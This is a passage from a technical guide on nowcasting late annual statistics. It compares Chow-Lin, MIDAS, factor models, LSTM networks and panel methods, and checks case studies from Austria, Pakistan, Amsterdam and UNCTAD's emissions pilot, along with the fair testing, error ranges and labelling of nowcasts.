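Here *u* is the gap between the target and the value the indicator implies, and *ρ* is the share of that gap that persists into the next quarter. Adding up four quarters gives an equation in figures that the office does have:

annual total = 4*a* + *b* × (sum of the indicator over four quarters) + (sum of the four gaps)

The office estimates *a* and *b* from the annual totals by generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for gaps that persist. It then spreads each year's gap over the four quarters so that they add up exactly to the official figure. For the *k*th quarter after the last official year, the estimate is

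*q* = *a* + *b* *z* + *ρ*ᵏ × (gap in the last official quarter)

The office nowcasts a missing year by summing its four quarterly figures, or by averaging them if the target is a rate.

The choice of *ρ* can matter a great deal. Suppose a target of about 100 a year ended its last official quarter 2 units above the value implied by the indicator:

| *ρ* | Added to the first missing year | Added to the second |
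|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The first estimate can therefore differ by 8 per cent with the same indicator and the same *b*. Twenty annual totals contain little information about how a gap fades from one quarter to the next, so software may report a value of *ρ* that looks more precise than it is. The calculation is worth repeating with several values of *ρ*. If the results differ widely, the indicator does not follow the target closely enough to be used for extrapolation.

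Chow-Lin works best when the indicator measures nearly the same activity as the target, as a production index does for value added. The IMF manual similarly advises compilers to keep the accounts closely linked to their source data and to leave forecasting models based on economic behaviour to other units, because behaviour changes over time. Two series that merely share a rising trend can fit closely in levels and then diverge. Setting *ρ* to 1 reduces this risk, because the method then depends on changes in the two series instead of their levels.

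### Mixed data sampling

Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, keeps the months separate but estimates a simple pattern for their weights instead of 12 unrelated coefficients. Let *x*ₜ,ⱼ be the input's growth in month *j* of year *t* compared with the same month a year earlier. The model is

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b* × (*w*₁*x*ₜ,₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*ₜ,₁₂) + *e*ₜ

A common choice for the weights is

*w*ⱼ = exp(*θ*₁*j* + *θ*₂*j*²) / (sum of the same expression over all 12 months)

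If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are both zero, every month has a weight of one twelfth, and the model is practically a bridge regression. If *θ*₁ is −0.1 and *θ*₂ is zero, January has three times the weight of December. Unequal weights could be useful for emissions from heating, which depend more on January than on July.

The forecaster estimates four numbers, *a*, *b* and the two *θ*'s, instead of the 13 needed when each month has its own coefficient. If the slope and the two *θ*'s count as three predictors, the rule given earlier requires a true R² of about 0.19 with 18 yearly observations, compared with 0.06 for an equally weighted average. The rule is only approximate here because the *θ*'s enter the equation non-linearly, but the unequal weights still have to improve the fit considerably to be worth estimating.

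MIDAS also avoids forecasting the missing months. If the input runs to June, the forecaster regresses past annual growth on January-to-June data alone and puts this year's six months into that equation. In the example, the forecaster uses a 12-month equation for 2024 and a six-month equation for 2025, then chains the two growth rates as before. Each additional month requires a new equation, estimated from the same few annual outcomes. The resulting change in weights can make the nowcast jump even when the new data are as expected.

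Setting the weights in advance is safer when the history is short. Someone nowcasting heating emissions could weight each month by its usual share of the year's heating fuel and estimate only *a* and *b*.

### Dynamic factor models

Bridge and MIDAS regressions can handle only a few inputs when the annual history is short. A dynamic factor model can use dozens, because it assumes that they all partly reflect one hidden monthly series, the factor *f*, which might represent the state of the economy. A simple version has four equations:

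each input: *x*ᵢ,ₘ = *λ*ᵢ *f*ₘ + *e*ᵢ,ₘ

the factor: *f*ₘ = *φ* *f*ₘ₋₁ + *u*ₘ

the target's hidden monthly growth: *g*ₘ = *μ* + *λ*_y *f*ₘ + *v*ₘ

the target's annual growth: *y* = (*g*_Dec + 2*g*_Nov + … + 12*g*_Jan + … + *g*_Feb, year before) / 12

The loading *λ* measures how strongly a series responds to the factor. The last equation, the aggregation equation, has the same weights as the growth of an annual average. It lets the model treat an annual figure as a monthly series with 11 missing values in every year.

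The Kalman filter estimates the factor month by month. It first predicts the factor from the previous month and then corrects the prediction with whatever data exist. With one input, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (*x* − *λ* × prediction), with *K* = *λP* / (*λ*²*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of the prediction's error, and *R* is the variance of the noise in the input. A noisier input therefore gets a smaller weight *K*.

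This procedure handles the ragged edge without special treatment. Suppose the predicted factor is 0, every available input is 1.5, and *P*, *λ* and *R* all equal 1. In a month with two inputs, each gets a weight of one third and the estimate rises to 1.0. In a month with one input, the weight is one half and the estimate rises to 0.75. With no inputs, the estimate stays at 0. The Kalman smoother then makes a second pass, backwards through the data, and uses later months to improve the estimates for earlier ones.

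The monthly data help estimate most of the coefficients, but the estimate of *λ*_y, the link between the factor and the target, still depends on the annual figures. A model can therefore estimate its factor very precisely even when there is almost no evidence that the factor matters for the target.

### Austria in 2020

In *Nowcasting and monitoring SDG 8*, Bilek-Steindl and Url (2022) used factor models to estimate six Austrian indicators of work and sustainable growth for 2020. Their data cutoff was 17 March 2021, when most quarterly inputs ran to the third or fourth quarter of 2020 and the annual targets generally ended in 2019. Eurostat published its assessment that June, so the nowcasts would have been available about three months earlier. The same approach could have produced rougher nowcasts from May 2020.

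They tried two kinds of model. The narrow kind had one factor and at most about 15 quarterly inputs, and they estimated all its coefficients together. The broad kind allowed two factors and used up to 72 inputs. For this they first calculated the factors from the inputs' common movements and then applied the Kalman filter. For each indicator, they compared ten specifications on up to six years from 2014 to 2019 and kept the one with the lowest RMSE:

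| Indicator | Annual values | Factor model RMSE | Carry-forward RMSE | Relative RMSE | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people not in work, education or training | 20 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 3 of 6 |
| Long-term unemployment | 18 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 3 of 6 |
| Deaths in accidents at work | 9 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3 of 6 |
| Workers at risk of poverty | 17 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2 of 4 |
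| People outside the labour force because of caring duties | 25 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 3 of 3 |
| Material consumption, thousand tonnes | 25 | 4,189 | 4,357 | 0.96 | 5 of 6 |

Only the indicator on caring duties shows a large gain over the carry-forward estimate, and its test covered three years. An ARIMA model using only that indicator's own past had an RMSE of 0.47, so most of the gain came from its steady downward trend. None of the differences was statistically significant. Choosing the best of ten specifications on the test years also makes the factor models look better than they would on new data.

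The year 2020 was not used to choose the models, so it is a fairer test. Bilek-Steindl and Url give both the nowcast and the first official figure for three indicators, in per cent:

| Indicator | 2019 | Nowcast for 2020 | Official figure for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people not in work, education or training | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Workers at risk of poverty | 7.6 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| People outside the labour force because of caring duties | about 18.4 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

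The 18.4 figure is calculated from the growth rates in the study. The nowcasts for young people and for caring duties were more accurate than the carry-forward estimates. For workers at risk of poverty, the nowcast was off by 1.6 points, while carrying the 2019 figure forward unchanged would have been off by 0.4.

The model failed because it treated rising unemployment as a sign of more poverty among workers. The indicator counts only people in work, and in 2020 many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of it. Short-time work schemes protected better-paid workers, so the share of workers who were poor fell. The model's 62 inputs were largely on the labour market, but its two loadings had p-values of 0.86 and 0.82, so the annual history had provided practically no evidence of a link between unemployment and poverty among workers.

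Bilek-Steindl and Url conclude that their nowcasts appear reliable, which is too generous given this error. Their test results better support their other conclusion, that simpler methods may still be a viable alternative.

### Annual GDP in Pakistan

Only about 45 per cent of countries have quarterly GDP, and Tajikistan is the only low-income country that currently publishes it, according to *An econometric framework to nowcast low-frequency data* (Qureshi, Ramayandi and Ahmad, 2026). The paper adapts a factor model for countries that measure GDP only once a year and tries it on Pakistan.

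Their dataset has 31 monthly, three quarterly and four annual series, including exports, cement sales, money supply, commodity prices and an index of global economic conditions. They estimated five versions of the model, each with a different selection of these series. For each month from July 2005 to June 2023, they removed the figures that would not yet have been published and nowcast GDP growth for the current fiscal year, which runs from July to June.

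The best version's RMSE fell from 2.29 percentage points in July, the first month of the fiscal year, to 1.16 in December and 0.83 in June. In the spring, it also did better than the forecasts that institutions published a month later:

| Estimate | RMSE, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Best version, March data | 0.96 |
| Other four versions, March data | 1.63–1.77 |
| ADB forecast, published in April | 1.58 |
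| Best version, April data | 0.86 |
| Other four versions, April data | 1.60–1.73 |
| Pakistan's provisional figure, May | 0.97 |
| IMF forecast, published in May | 1.36 |

The other four versions did worse than both institutions. Qureshi and colleagues built the best version after seeing how the other four had done on the same 18 years, so its lead is partly due to hindsight. The institutions also had a harder task, because they worked with the data available at the time, while the model used fully revised figures. The model also seems to have had GDP figures six months after each year ended, which is the usual delay now, although Pakistan used to publish them after about 18 months.

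A comparison with interpolation is more informative about the aggregation equation. Qureshi and colleagues converted annual GDP into artificial quarterly figures, using straight lines or smooth curves, and put them into a standard quarterly factor model with the same inputs. In the last month of the fiscal year, this gave an RMSE of 1.95 or 1.90, compared with 0.83 for the model that used annual GDP directly. Interpolated quarters change too smoothly to give the model enough information about sudden downturns. They did not test Chow-Lin, which uses an indicator to shape the quarterly figures.

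Two results suggest caution about even the best version. The first nowcasts used just over 60 months of data but at most five annual GDP growth rates, and the estimates before 2010 were visibly noisier. The errors also rose to between 1.05 and 1.16 once a fiscal year was over, although more data about that year had come out, and more data should not make a well-specified model less accurate. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that data on the new year may have interfered with the estimate.

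Their manuscript also contains an error that matters to anyone copying the equations. It sets the mean of the annual series at 23 times the monthly mean. The aggregation equation has 23 weights, but the multiplier should be their sum, which is 144 because the manuscript omits the division by 12.

If a country has few timely series of its own, foreign data may help. *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages* (Akbal and Giannone, 2026) estimates missing quarterly GDP from annual figures and more frequent data for the rest of the world.

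### A quick survey and a slow register

Sometimes a timely survey measures the same quantity as a late official register. The forecaster then only needs to allow for the survey's noise and any systematic difference between the two, without having to find an economic link between different quantities.

Harlaar, Commandeur and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Early Warning Models with Applications*, studied the share of Amsterdam's population in the labour force. The figure from tax and employee insurance registers covers everyone, but comes out about five quarters late. The Dutch labour force survey gives a monthly figure for the whole country within two weeks, with sampling error. In simplified form, their model is

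register = trend + seasonal pattern + small irregular movements

survey = constant + *θ* × trend + seasonal pattern + sampling error

The full model allows the register and the survey to share more than one trend. Each person in the survey is interviewed five times, three months apart, so an unrepresentative group affects several results. The model also accounts for this, because treating those results as independent would give the survey too much weight.

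The Kalman filter sets the survey's weight. If a forecast from the register's own past is typically off by 1 percentage point and the survey by 0.5, and the errors are independent, this weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. If the survey's error is 2 points, its weight falls to 20 per cent.

Harlaar and colleagues tested the model on the 44 quarters from 2011 to 2021. With the register alone, the average error was 1.61 per cent of the actual figure. With the survey, it was between 1.01 and 1.14 per cent, depending on the version of the model and how many months of the current quarter were available. Waiting for the quarter's third month made little difference.

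Almost all of the gain came when the trend changed. These are the average percentage errors for one of the better versions, with all three months of survey data:

| Period | Register alone | With the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| 2014–2019 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 2020–2021 | 4.54 | 1.94 |

The survey did not improve the estimates during the steady rise of 2014–2019. A statistical office that tested it only on those years would have rejected it just before it became most useful.

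The study also tested letting the trend change more quickly for a few quarters, a common response to the pandemic. This improved forecasts one quarter ahead but made the five-quarter nowcasts worse, with average errors of 1.13 to 1.57 per cent. A more flexible trend reacts faster to a sudden drop, but it can also extend that drop over all the missing quarters. The same can happen when an annual target is missing two or three years.

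This target had 76 quarterly values. An annual register covering the same 19 years would have only 19, which provide much less evidence about *θ* and the size of the irregular movements. In that case, the forecaster could set *θ* to 1 if the survey covers the same people and uses the same definition, and take the sampling error from the survey's documentation. The forecaster would then only need to estimate the average difference between the two sources.

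### Matching the method to the history

The limits in this table are rough, and they assume a fairly strong link between the input and the target:

| Values of the target | Reasonable choice | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Average past change, or an input with a coefficient set in advance | A change of trend, or a coefficient that doesn't fit the country |
| 10 to 20 | Bridge regression with one input; for totals, Chow-Lin with several values of *ρ* | The link changes, or the two series only share a trend |
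| 20 to 30 | Factor model with one factor; MIDAS with weights set in advance | The factor has little to do with the target |
| More than 30, including quarterly values | MIDAS with estimated weights; factor models with two factors | The extra coefficients fit past noise |

The Austrian results are consistent with the lower limits. The factor model for deaths at work, which had nine annual values, did worse than the carry-forward estimate. The factor models with 17 to 20 values did about as well as that estimate or slightly better.

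A forecaster with 15 annual values and 40 monthly inputs can combine two of the methods by extracting one factor from the monthly data, averaging it over each year and using it as the only input in a bridge regression. This still fails if the common movement of the inputs is unrelated to the target.

Method rankings from GDP studies are a poor guide to this choice. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp 2022) compared 12 methods on US quarterly GDP growth through three crises. The two best were a neural network of the type in UNCTAD's emissions pilot and a Bayesian vector autoregression, which models all the series jointly and shrinks their many coefficients. But the US data go back to 1947 and cover around 300 quarters. A series of 20 annual values gives such flexible methods about one fifteenth as many outcomes to learn from.

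## Testing a nowcast when only a few years can be checked

A forecaster can estimate a nowcast's likely accuracy by producing it for an earlier year, using only the data available at the time, and comparing it with the official figure published later. For an annual statistic, only four or five years may be available for this test. With so few years, a careless test can be badly misleading, and even a careful one leaves considerable uncertainty about the nowcast's accuracy.

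### What makes a test fair

Four rules cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Use only data that were public on the date of the simulated nowcast, including values of the target itself. With a two-year lag, someone nowcasting 2015 in July 2016 knows the target only up to 2013.
2. Compare the errors with those of a benchmark that uses the same information.
3. Keep the last years out of every decision about the model, and look at them once. If the forecaster changes the inputs after seeing the result, those years no longer provide an independent test.
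4. Decide in advance which edition of the official figure counts as the truth.

*High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2025) is a good example of the first two rules. It nowcasts annual figures for the 50 US states for 2009–2018 and imitates the ragged edge by adding each week's data and each late annual figure only when it would have come out. The benchmark for its energy consumption model is the average of past values available on the same date. The estimation period starts in 1990 and grows by a year at a time (an expanding window).

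An expanding window also allows more tests with a short history. With growth rates for 2001–2018, a forecaster could nowcast every year from 2009 and have ten errors to examine, including those for the financial crisis and the recovery. However, in July 2010 the target would have been known only up to 2007, so the first nowcast would rest on seven observations, enough for a regression with at most one input.

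The fourth rule matters because official figures keep changing. In the IEA's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion 2019 Highlights* (2019), the world figure for 2018 was the agency's own early estimate from March 2019. The IEA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Energy* (2022) describes a change in GDP sources that altered GDP-based indicators by different amounts in different countries. The price base has also changed. The World Bank's *Goal 9* page uses 2010 dollars for emissions per unit of GDP, while the United Nations metadata (2021) use 2017 dollars. A perfect nowcast in one price base would look wrong next to an official level in the other, so comparing growth rates is safer.

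The first official release is the right standard for judging a nowcast if users will act on that release. A later revision is better if they want to know what happened to emissions. A forecaster can report errors against both, but should choose the main standard before seeing any results.

### True and simulated vintages

A true vintage is a copy of the data saved at the time. To simulate one, a forecaster deletes from today's data whatever would not have been published yet, based on each series' usual lag. This reproduces the ragged edge, but the remaining values include all the revisions made since. A test on simulated vintages therefore usually makes a model look somewhat more accurate than it would have been at the time.

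UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has tested nowcasts on both simulated and true vintages. An earlier UNCTAD test of world trade nowcasts used simulated vintages for late 2016 to 2019. Hopp (2021), in *Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis*, used true ones, saved monthly from March 2020 and weekly from that August. Hopp could not test the first quarter of 2020 because UNCTAD only started saving data systematically after it ended. Nobody can save a vintage afterwards, so an agency considering a nowcast should start saving its inputs now, even if it has no model yet.

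True vintages also show what users would have seen as the data arrived. The value of world goods exports fell by 16.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. In July, the dynamic factor model predicted a fall almost 8 percentage points larger, because the bad figures for April and May were out and many of the better ones for June were not. By early September, its estimate was close to the actual figure. In the next quarter, exports rose by 21.6 per cent, but the final estimates from both the factor model and a neural network were 12.8 per cent.

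### The carbon dioxide pilot

The emissions trial by Hopp and colleagues, UNCTAD's pilot for the SDG indicators, documents every step of building and testing a nowcast. The trial had 18 yearly growth rates of the target and about 180 candidate inputs.

Their model was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which is a neural network for sequences. It goes through the inputs in order, one month at a time, and carries a set of numbers, called its memory, from each month to the next. In simplified form, each step is

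new memory = *k* × old memory + *a* × new information

The network calculates *k* and *a*, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current month's data and its own previous output, so a shock in January can fade quickly or still affect the estimate in December. A small LSTM with nine inputs and ten memory cells has about 800 coefficients, but the pilot had at most 14 growth rates to train on. Forecasters limit the resulting noise by stopping the training early or by averaging several networks, as Hopp did with ten networks for world trade. Hopp and colleagues chose the LSTM mainly because open-source software for it was available.

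They divided the history as follows:

| Years | Growth rates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2011 | 11 | Train the candidate models |
| 2012–2014 | 3 | Validation: choose the inputs and settings |
| 2001–2014 | 14 | Train the chosen model again |
| 2015–2018 | 4 | Final test |

There were far too many possible combinations of inputs to try them all, so Hopp and colleagues drew hundreds of random sets, trained a few versions of the network on each and compared their errors in 2012–2014. They then tried more settings for the three best models and kept the best one, which had nine inputs. To see how the nowcast would change over time, they simulated the data available in December of the target year and six and ten months after that, using the publication lags they had observed between April 2020 and October 2021.

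These are the errors they report for yearly growth, in percentage points:

| Period | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, 2012–2014 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Test, 2015–2018 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The model's nine inputs are not all available until about July of the following year. With all nine, the model was very accurate for 2012 and 2013 but missed the large fall in 2014. In the test, it followed the faster decline of 2015–2017 and the smaller fall in 2018.

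### Checking the reported errors

The validation RMSE of 2.4 and MAE of 1.1 cannot both come from the same three yearly errors. With *n* errors, the RMSE is at most √*n* times the MAE, and it reaches that limit when all errors but one are zero. The limit for three errors is 1.73, but the ratio here is 2.2, which requires at least five errors.

Hopp and colleagues may have averaged over the three simulated dates as well, which would give nine errors. But another limit holds for any number of errors:

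largest error ≥ RMSE² / MAE = 2.4² / 1.1 ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Allowing for rounding, the published figures imply that the largest error was at least 4.8 points. The paper describes this error as an overestimate for 2014. Since the ratio never fell by more than 3.3 per cent in a single year, the model would have had to predict a rise of at least 1.5 per cent. That is conceivable with early data, but a misprint seems more likely. If the MAE is correct and the errors for 2012 and 2013 were close to zero, the model missed 2014 by about 3.3 points and the RMSE was about 1.9.

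The good results for 2012 and 2013 are weak evidence. Every model that Hopp and colleagues tried overestimated 2014, so their choice of model depended largely on the other two years. If 300 equally good models had independent errors, the lowest RMSE over two years would typically be about a twentieth of the true value just by chance, in the same way that a wide search finds false correlations. The effect is smaller for real models because they share inputs and make similar errors.

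The test errors pass both checks and imply that the largest of the four was between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 points. Hopp and colleagues do not compare the errors with a benchmark, but the official series allows a rough comparison. The ratio fell by 3.3 per cent in 2015, the largest fall in the series, and by less in each of the next three years. The error of any constant prediction is therefore known for 2015 and bounded for the other years. The UN's published values for 2000 and 2023 give an average fall of 1.4 per cent a year. Nowarski's *CO2 Emissions per GDP* (2022) calculates 1.6 per cent for 1990–2020, and Enerdata's *CO2 intensity* gives 2.2 per cent for 2010–2019.

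| Predicted yearly change | Error in 2015 | RMSE, 2015–2018 | Relative RMSE of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (carry-forward) | 3.3 | 1.65–3.3 | 0.21–0.42 |
| −1.4% | 1.9 | 0.95–1.9 | 0.37–0.74 |
| −1.6% | 1.7 | 0.85–1.7 | 0.41–0.82 |
| −2.2% | 1.1 | 0.55–2.0 | 0.35–1.27 |

The model clearly beat the carry-forward estimate and probably also beat the average past change. Nobody could have used the 2.2 per cent average in 2015, because it includes later years. The falls became faster from 2014 on, so the average available at the time was probably no larger than 1.4 or 1.6 per cent.

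Some of this lead may come from information that a forecaster would not have had. The inputs for 2015 were complete in July 2016, but the final model had also trained on the official figure for 2014, which was not yet public then. That figure was particularly useful because the decline sped up in 2014. One of the nine inputs was an OECD forecast of GDP. If Hopp and colleagues took it from the current database, its values for 2015 may have been the GDP growth that the OECD later recorded, not the forecast people saw at the time.

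Subtracting GDP growth from an early estimate of emissions growth would have been a stronger benchmark. The IEA had such an estimate for 2018 by March 2019, four months before the model's inputs for that year were complete. A model that has to wait until July for its data should do better than this subtraction, but the pilot did not test whether it does.

### The nowcast for 2020

The pilot's nowcast for 2020 changed direction during the year and ended at a fall close to the 2014–2018 average. That average was probably between 2.2 per cent, which is Enerdata's figure for a decade that includes slower years, and the maximum of 3.3 per cent.

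The United Nations' *CO2 emission estimates* (2024) put world emissions from fuel combustion at 32.85 billion tonnes in 2019 and 31.24 billion in 2020, a fall of 4.9 per cent. World GDP fell by about 3 per cent, so the ratio changed by

0.951 / 0.97 − 1 ≈ −2.0 per cent

EDGAR's *2021 report* (2021) and the IEA's *Global Energy Review* give slightly larger falls in emissions, of 5.1 and 5.2 per cent, partly because they include industrial processes. With those figures, the ratio fell by 2.2 or 2.3 per cent. Revisions to GDP could change the result by a few tenths of a percentage point. The nowcast was therefore probably right to within about one percentage point, in a year when both components moved far more than usual.

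Comparing the nowcast with EDGAR's own figure for the ratio would have led to a different conclusion. EDGAR reports that emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.4 per cent in 2020. Since emissions fell by 5.1 per cent, this would mean that world GDP rose by 0.3 per cent, which it did not. It is worth checking that a published figure agrees with its components before judging a nowcast by it.

The good result for 2020 is weak evidence for the model, because the 2014–2018 average, a fall of 1.4 per cent, would have given practically the same estimate. That average would have been much less accurate for 2021. The IEA's *Global Energy Review* puts growth that year at 6 per cent for emissions and 5.9 per cent for world output, so the ratio hardly changed and the average would have been wrong by 1.5 points. In 2010, after the financial crisis, emissions grew by 6.2 per cent and output by 5.1 per cent,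 so the ratio rose by about 1 per cent and the average would have been wrong by 2.4 points. A model could be really useful in such years, but the test period did not include one.

### What four test years can establish

The sign test is a simple way to check how likely a model's record would be by luck alone. It counts the years in which the model was closer to the official figure than the benchmark was. If neither is better, each year is like a coin toss, and the probability that the model wins in all of four test years is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Even a perfect record over four years therefore does not meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

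The table also shows how uncertain the RMSE is. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero.

| Test years | Wins needed at the 5% threshold | Chance of reaching it if the model truly wins 70% of years | 95% range for the true RMSE if the test gives 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | 0% | 0.4–2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 0.4–1.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 0.5–1.2 |
| 20 | 15 | 42% | 0.5–1.0 |

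With only four years to check, the true RMSE could be almost three times as large as the measured one. Even ten years would usually be too few to confirm that a good model is better than the benchmark, so a failed significance test doesn't prove that a model is useless. The choice between a model and a simple average therefore has to depend partly on whether there is a clear reason for the inputs to move with the target.

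Testing several targets at once adds less evidence than it seems to. In Hopp's comparison of trade nowcasts, the neural network did better than the factor model in 10 of 15 combinations of series and quarter. Fifteen coin tosses would give ten or more heads about 15 per cent of the time. The 15 results are also correlated, because the value and the volume of goods exports rise and fall together. Results for the 50 US states are correlated too, because the states share recessions and cold winters. The study of their emissions describes some of its results as merely indicative because of the small sample.

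### Putting an honest range around the estimate

An error range based on four test years has to allow for the fact that the RMSE itself is uncertain. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the range is

estimate ± *t* × RMSE

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are test errors. For four errors, *t* is 1.53 for an 80 per cent range and 2.78 for a 95 per cent range. The pilot's RMSE of 0.7 therefore gives ±1.1 points and ±1.9 points. The more familiar multipliers of 1.28 and 1.96 would give ±0.9 and ±1.4, which is too narrow.

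A second method needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the new year is like the four test years, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the five. It has a one in five chance of being the largest, so the largest of the four past errors gives an 80 per cent range. For the pilot, that range is between ±0.8 and ±1.2 points, which agrees with the first method. A 95 per cent range of this kind would require 19 test years, so an agency with four should publish an 80 per cent range.

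These ranges apply to one year's growth. For the level after three missing years, the 80 per cent range is about ±1.9 per cent if the errors are independent and ±3.2 per cent if they all go the same way. The last year also needs a wider range when its inputs are incomplete. The forecaster can estimate that range by repeating the test with the data as they would have stood at the same point in earlier years.

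The greater danger is that the new year will be nothing like the test years, and all four test years in the pilot were calm. One remedy is to calculate the benchmark's errors over the whole history, including years such as 2009 and 2010, and to use the range of those errors for the nowcast unless the model has a record of doing better in bad years. This range will often be uncomfortably wide, but it is based on errors the benchmark would have made on the published series.

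Once a nowcast has been running for some years, the agency can check the ranges themselves. The simplest check is to count how many official figures fell inside. The study of US states uses the quantile score, which also penalises ranges that are too wide. For the upper end *q* of an 80 per cent range and an official figure *y*, the score is

0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if it is below

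A lower score is better. A figure one point above the range costs 0.9, while each point of unnecessary width costs 0.1.

### Labelling, revising and replacing a nowcast

Hopp and colleagues advise making it clear to users that a nowcast is an estimate that may change, and telling them when the official figure has replaced it. A footnote is not enough, because people download the numbers without it. The status needs its own column in the data file. This is what a complete label could look like for a nowcast of emissions per unit of GDP, with invented values:

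| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference period | 2025 |
| Value (2023 = 100) | 96.0 |
| Status | Nowcast |
| 80% range | 94.5–97.5 |
| Last official year | 2023 |
| Data cutoff | 1 July 2026 |
| Model version | 1.2 |
| Next update | January 2027 |
| Official figure expected | 2028 |

A nowcast can change because new input data have come out, an agency has revised old data, an official value has replaced an estimate, or the forecaster has changed the model. Each update should give these reasons separately. Suppose the emissions estimates were 98 for 2024 and 96 for 2025, and the official figure for 2024 turns out to be 99. If the predicted fall of 2 per cent for 2025 stays the same, the estimate for that year rises to 97. Without an explanation, users might think emissions had got worse in 2025.

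For an annual statistic, two updates a year on fixed dates are probably enough. After reaching its low point in July 2020, the factor model's estimate for the value of exports moved by almost 10 points within weeks, and the neural network's moved by 7. Users who saw every update would have learned more about the order in which data came out than about trade.

When the official figure arrives, it replaces the nowcast in the main series, and the old nowcast goes into a public archive with its date and error. As the archive grows, it becomes the best test of the model, because nobody can adjust a model to figures that do not exist yet. Outsiders have already checked OECD nowcasts and poverty nowcasts this way.

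### Concerns of official statisticians

MacFeely, then UNCTAD's chief statistician, lists doubts about nowcasts in official statistics. They concern the robustness of the methods, the mixing of "hard" and "soft" data, revisions to the underlying data, confusion among users, and the relevance of nowcasting to some areas of development.

Labels and an archive of errors clear up much of the confusion and let outsiders judge how robust a method is. Testing can partly settle whether to mix hard data, which measure quantities such as exports, with soft data, which record opinions such as consumer confidence. If a confidence survey improves the nowcast in a fair test, there is no reason to exclude it. But a statistical office does not control most outside sources, and a provider can change its questions or stop publishing, so it is sensible to keep a simpler version of the model that works without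 them.

The concern about relevance is harder to answer because, as MacFeely notes, suitable inputs are scarcer for social, humanitarian and environmental statistics than for economic ones. No testing procedure can make up for that shortage, and for such statistics it may be best not to publish a nowcast. Hopp and colleagues also warn that nowcasting will not solve the problem of late and missing data, and call for more investment in the statistics themselves.

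Shocks are the most serious problem. The UN workshop on nowcasting in February 2020 barely discussed them. Less than six weeks later the pandemic made them urgent, and UNCTAD's models needed an extensive redesign. Redesigning a model in a crisis is reasonable, but the old model's test results do not apply to the new one. An agency that does this should give the new model a new version number, widen the range and say that the model has no track record yet. It should also decide beforehand when to suspend a nowcast, for example when several inputs are further from their averages than in any year in the training data.

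Participants at the workshop wanted to take the unsettled question of who owns a nowcast of a UN indicator to the member states, and set up an informal network to work on methods. For world and regional figures, the agency that compiles the official statistic seems the natural publisher, as UNIDO is for manufacturing value added. A nowcast for a single country is more sensitive, because it can contradict the figure the national office later publishes. The office should at least see the nowcast first, along with the model's past errors for that country.

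## Pooling countries when each has a short history

Ten annual values of a statistic from one country can support a model with only one or two coefficients. If forty other countries publish the same statistic, a forecaster can combine all the countries' data in a panel and estimate the coefficients from about 400 values. The OECD has used panels to nowcast trade in value added and labour productivity, and official figures now exist for some of the years it estimated.

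### What a panel adds

The simplest panel model is

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b* *x*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is the target's yearly change in country *i* and year *t*, and *x* is an explanatory series. All countries share the slope *b*, but each has its own constant *a*ᵢ, called its fixed effect. This constant captures the country's own trend, such as a typical fall of half a point a year.

Fixed effects also mean that the slope is estimated only from changes over time within each country. Least squares in effect subtracts each country's average from *y* and *x* and fits the slope to what is left. This removes lasting differences between countries, such as richer places being brighter at night.

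Panels help most when histories are short. With ten years and five predictors, a regression for one country has an expected squared error of 2.9*s*² by the formula given earlier, where *s*² is the variance of the noise. In a large panel, estimating the slopes adds little error and estimating the country's own constant adds *s*²/10, so the expected squared error is not far above 1.1*s*². The forecaster can even include a country with five values, because its data are needed only to estimate its own constant.

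These figures assume that the slope is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that slopes vary between countries with standard deviation *τ*. The pooled slope is then off by about *τ* for a typical country. For one predictor with a variance of 1, the country's own estimate is typically off by *s*/√(*n* − 3), which is 0.38*s* with ten years and 0.21*s* with 25. Pooling gives the better slope if *τ* is smaller than that, so short histories justify pooling countries that differ quite a lot. A compromise is to average the two slopes, with this weight on the country's own:

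*τ*² / (*τ*² + error variance of the country's own slope)

Pooling also works badly if one country is much more volatile than the rest. A country whose noise is three times as large contributes nine times as much to the sum of squared errors, so the model may fit that country at the expense of the others. Dividing each country's series by its own standard deviation reduces the problem.

### Shared shocks

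A panel of 41 countries over 25 years has 1,025 observations, but many of them repeat the same information. In 2009 and 2020, nearly every economy was hit at once. If the model missed the effect in one country, it probably missed it in most of the others too. For the slope on one predictor, the effective number of observations is roughly

*NT* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*ₓ*ρ*ₑ)

where *N* is the number of countries and *T* the number of years. *ρ*ₓ is the correlation of the predictor between two countries in the same year, and *ρ*ₑ is the same for the unexplained part of the target. The correlations in this table are illustrative:

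| Predictor | *ρ*ₓ | *ρ*ₑ | Effective observations out of 1,025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly local, such as a harvest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 466 |
| Partly shared, such as GDP growth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 146 |
| The same everywhere, such as the oil price | 1 | 0.3 | 79 |
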